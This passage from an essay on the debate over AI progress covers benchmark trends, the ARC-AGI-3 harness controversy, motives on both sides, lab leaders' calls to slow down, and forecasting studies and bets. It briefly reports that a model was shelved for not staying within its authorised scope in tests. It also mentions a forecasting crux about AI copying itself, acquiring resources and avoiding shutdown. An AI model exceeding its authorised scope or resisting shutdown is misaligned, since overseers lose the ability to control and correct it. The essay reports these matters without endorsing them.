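| December 2024 | OpenAI announced o3, with big gains in mathematics and on ARC-AGI puzzles | AGI may be close |
| February 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the model developed as Orion | Bigger models have stopped paying off |
| August 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5 | A wall again; *The New Yorker* asked whether AI would get much better |
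| February 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models on the same day | The exponential is intact |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview | Alarm about a sudden acceleration |

METR's measurements were much steadier than public opinion about AI progress. GPT-5, which prompted some of the loudest talk that progress had hit a wall, had a time horizon of about three hours, compared with about 40 minutes for o1 eight months earlier. At that rate, the time horizon doubled every four months or less, faster than the long-run trend. But many users compared GPT-5 with o3, released less than four months earlier, and with the expectations OpenAI had built around the name.

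A steady trend could produce this cycle. Suppose ability doubles every 4.7 months, a leading model comes out every two months, and each model typically lands half a doubling above or below the trend by chance. The average gain between releases is then 0.43 doublings, smaller than the typical random difference between them of about 0.7. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, about 27 per cent of new models will be no better than the last, and the same share will improve by more than twice the average gain. Commentators who judged one release at a time would announce that progress had stalled about once every seven or eight months, and that it had sharply accelerated just as often.

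This doesn't show that the trend is steady, since a real stall would also begin with a disappointing release. So one release is poor evidence either way, and several in a row are much better.

Reporting on revenue follows the same pattern. On 2 November Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had returned to an operating loss. Quarterly growth had fallen from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*, though 47 per cent a quarter is still nearly fivefold a year. The filing with October's $10 billion jump appeared eight days later, and on 19 November the shares closed 17 per cent above their offer price, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

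### One model, two scores

Sceptics and boosters can sometimes both use the same result to support their case. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with a tailored version. The test consists of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the nonprofit ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored less than 1 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 per cent in July, and ARC Prize published Astra's scores on 3 September.

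This software, called a harness, gives the model the current state of the puzzle, manages its record of earlier steps and carries out its moves. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models, while the tailored one uses features OpenAI designed to manage that record.

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web's headline said that OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness. Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, though ARC Prize hadn't claimed that it was.

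Boosters can argue that the score with the better harness shows what the technology can do, because people also solve puzzles with notes and scratch paper, and customers buy a whole system. Sceptics can answer that the test is supposed to measure how well a model copes with something new. If OpenAI's engineers worked out in advance what a model needs to remember in puzzles like these, they did part of the adapting themselves.

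The right figure for comparisons with earlier models is 62.7 per cent, but even that is a problem for sceptics, because it is more than double the July score. The higher figure shows that a complete system can master these puzzles, but not how much the model contributed. ARC Prize could find out by freezing OpenAI's harness and running it on new puzzles of a different kind. A score that stayed near 100 per cent would answer the sceptics' objection, while a fall to 60 per cent would largely confirm it.

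### Arguments from motive

When the evidence fails to persuade, people often try to explain why their opponents disagree. In his Foundation for American Innovation essay, Samuel Hammond attributes the repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness". He likens people who expect to cope easily with AI to beachgoers who think they can ride out a tsunami from a high-rise.

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that AI hype rests on widespread dissatisfaction with modern life and on the natural human tendency to believe that one's own time is the most important in history. He thinks believers want deliverance from boring jobs, illness and death, and that this is why they get so angry with anyone who expects tomorrow to be much like today.

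Part of his complaint is fair and doesn't depend on this psychology. He praises a careful essay by Scott Alexander on embryo selection, then points out that Alexander asks near the end whether people will still be getting type 2 diabetes in 2070, as if AI might well have abolished ageing by then. Alexander gave evidence for his claims about embryos but offered nothing comparable for this one.

The psychological part is much weaker, and deBoer's own essay shows how it can go wrong. The political scientist Yascha Mounk had criticised people who dismiss AI, and deBoer suspected that Mounk was defensive because he now let AI do most of his writing. Mounk objected strongly, and deBoer added a note saying he believed him. The guess was wrong, and it had no bearing on whether Mounk's arguments were right.

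deBoer also asks believers to show him the changes instead of promising them, and uses cars as his standard, since they had transformed the American landscape within a quarter of a century of becoming a mass product. By that standard, chatbots have until about 2047. A sceptic can reasonably say that the transformation hasn't happened yet, but its absence after four years is weak evidence that it won't.

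People on both sides commonly have financial or emotional motives for their views. AI executives need investors and customers to believe in rapid progress. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who calls language models a dead end for human-level intelligence, also has a commercial interest, because he has founded a company to develop an alternative. Professional pride can lead programmers to dismiss a machine that does in minutes what they spent years learning to do, and it can lead AI researchers to exaggerate their field's importance. Fear may make some people refuse to think about losing their jobs and make others too quick to see a threat in the data.

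A motive is a reason to give someone's word less weight, sometimes much less. Suppose a company would praise its next model 95 per cent of the time if the model were excellent and 90 per cent of the time if it were mediocre. Its praise would then be almost no evidence that the model is excellent. But this applies only to claims we have to take on trust. Anyone can check Schrittwieser's predictions, which give dates, or Witkin's criticisms of METR without knowing either man's motives.

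### What the calls to slow down do to the charge of hype

The simple charge of hype became harder to make in 2026, when the heads of leading laboratories began asking for slower progress. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the call. Later that month Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

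Some sceptics have long argued that warnings of catastrophe are advertising, because they make the product sound powerful. But shelving a finished model is expensive if the aim is only to advertise. The warnings also carry legal risks. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm, and executives who discuss such harm in public make that accusation easier to prove.

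Words without actions are much weaker evidence. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) compares Amodei's September appeal with the company's conduct two months later. Anthropic released new versions of its leading model on 9 November, and the next day disclosed about $900 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing. It then sold shares for $81 billion. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). He could sincerely believe in the danger and still think his company must stay at the front, but a sceptic can fairly wait to see what he gives up. An industry-wide slowdown could also help today's leaders keep their lead.

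The evidence therefore supports the view that the laboratories' leaders believe their own forecasts. It is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are correct, because sincere people have often been wrong about technology. Amodei's appeal also assumes that dangerous levels of ability are close, which is the point in dispute. An extra year or two would hardly matter if they were 50 years away.

### Attempts to argue more productively

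Researchers have studied whether people with opposing views can persuade each other under better conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest such study from June to October 2022, in the same tournament whose participants underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks to humanity. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later worked in mixed teams. The institute paid them for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

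After four months, the typical superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the typical AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The institute found that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active.

One possible explanation was that they hadn't engaged closely enough with each other's arguments, so in 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion.

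| Group | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

These medians are for an existential catastrophe, which includes some outcomes short of extinction. The two groups' estimates moved slightly closer together but still differed more than a hundredfold.

The institute also asked them to look for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. A consistent forecaster's numbers have to satisfy

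P = q × P(yes) + (1 − q) × P(no)

where P is the present forecast, q is the chance that the answer will be yes, and P(yes) and P(no) are the forecasts after each answer. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and gives a 25 per cent chance that testers will find a particular dangerous ability by 2030. If finding it would raise her forecast to 35 per cent, then not finding it has to lower her forecast to 15. The exercise makes people say in advance how much a quiet decade would reassure them, which the participants in the Schubert exchange never did.

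One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of 20.

People who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree widely about the consequences. Both groups thought very capable AI was likely to arrive by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances, 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned, that AI would do humanity severe harm at some point in the next thousand years. They differed over how quickly events would follow, how far to trust theoretical arguments about something without precedent, and who had the burden of proof.

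Writers who disagree can also look for common ground. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* had often been treated as opposites when contributors to both, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They expected most existing benchmarks to saturate before long, but thought AI might still fail at mundane tasks.

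They also agreed on the need for more transparency and auditing, for governments that could follow what AI companies were doing, and for watchfulness against any secret attempt to set off an intelligence explosion. They may have agreed on these points all along, so the statement doesn't show that anyone had changed their mind. They still disagreed about how likely strong AGI was in the near future and how fast AI could improve itself. But they had narrowed a clash between two world views to a few questions about what happens next, and had shown that some policies didn't need to wait for the answers.

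Bets are the simplest way to make people be specific, but a bet on catastrophe is hard to design because nobody can collect after the end of the world. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky solved this by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. That is equivalent to a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. Many people who expect to be alive in 2030 borrow on worse terms, so Yudkowsky's acceptance is only weak evidence of his confidence that AI will end the world by then.

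Caplan learned more from a bet about something he could observe. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT one of his economics exams, graded it a D, and bet that no AI would earn As on at least five of six such exams before 2029. Less than three months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and got an A. Caplan said he now expected to lose, and wrote that after decades of false alarms "GPT-4 is the wolf". He changed his mind after one exam result, while most of the institute's forecasters had not changed theirs after months of discussion.

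At the end of 2024, Marcus made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI. They listed ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even at those odds, so he has taken a much stronger position than most extrapolators would defend.
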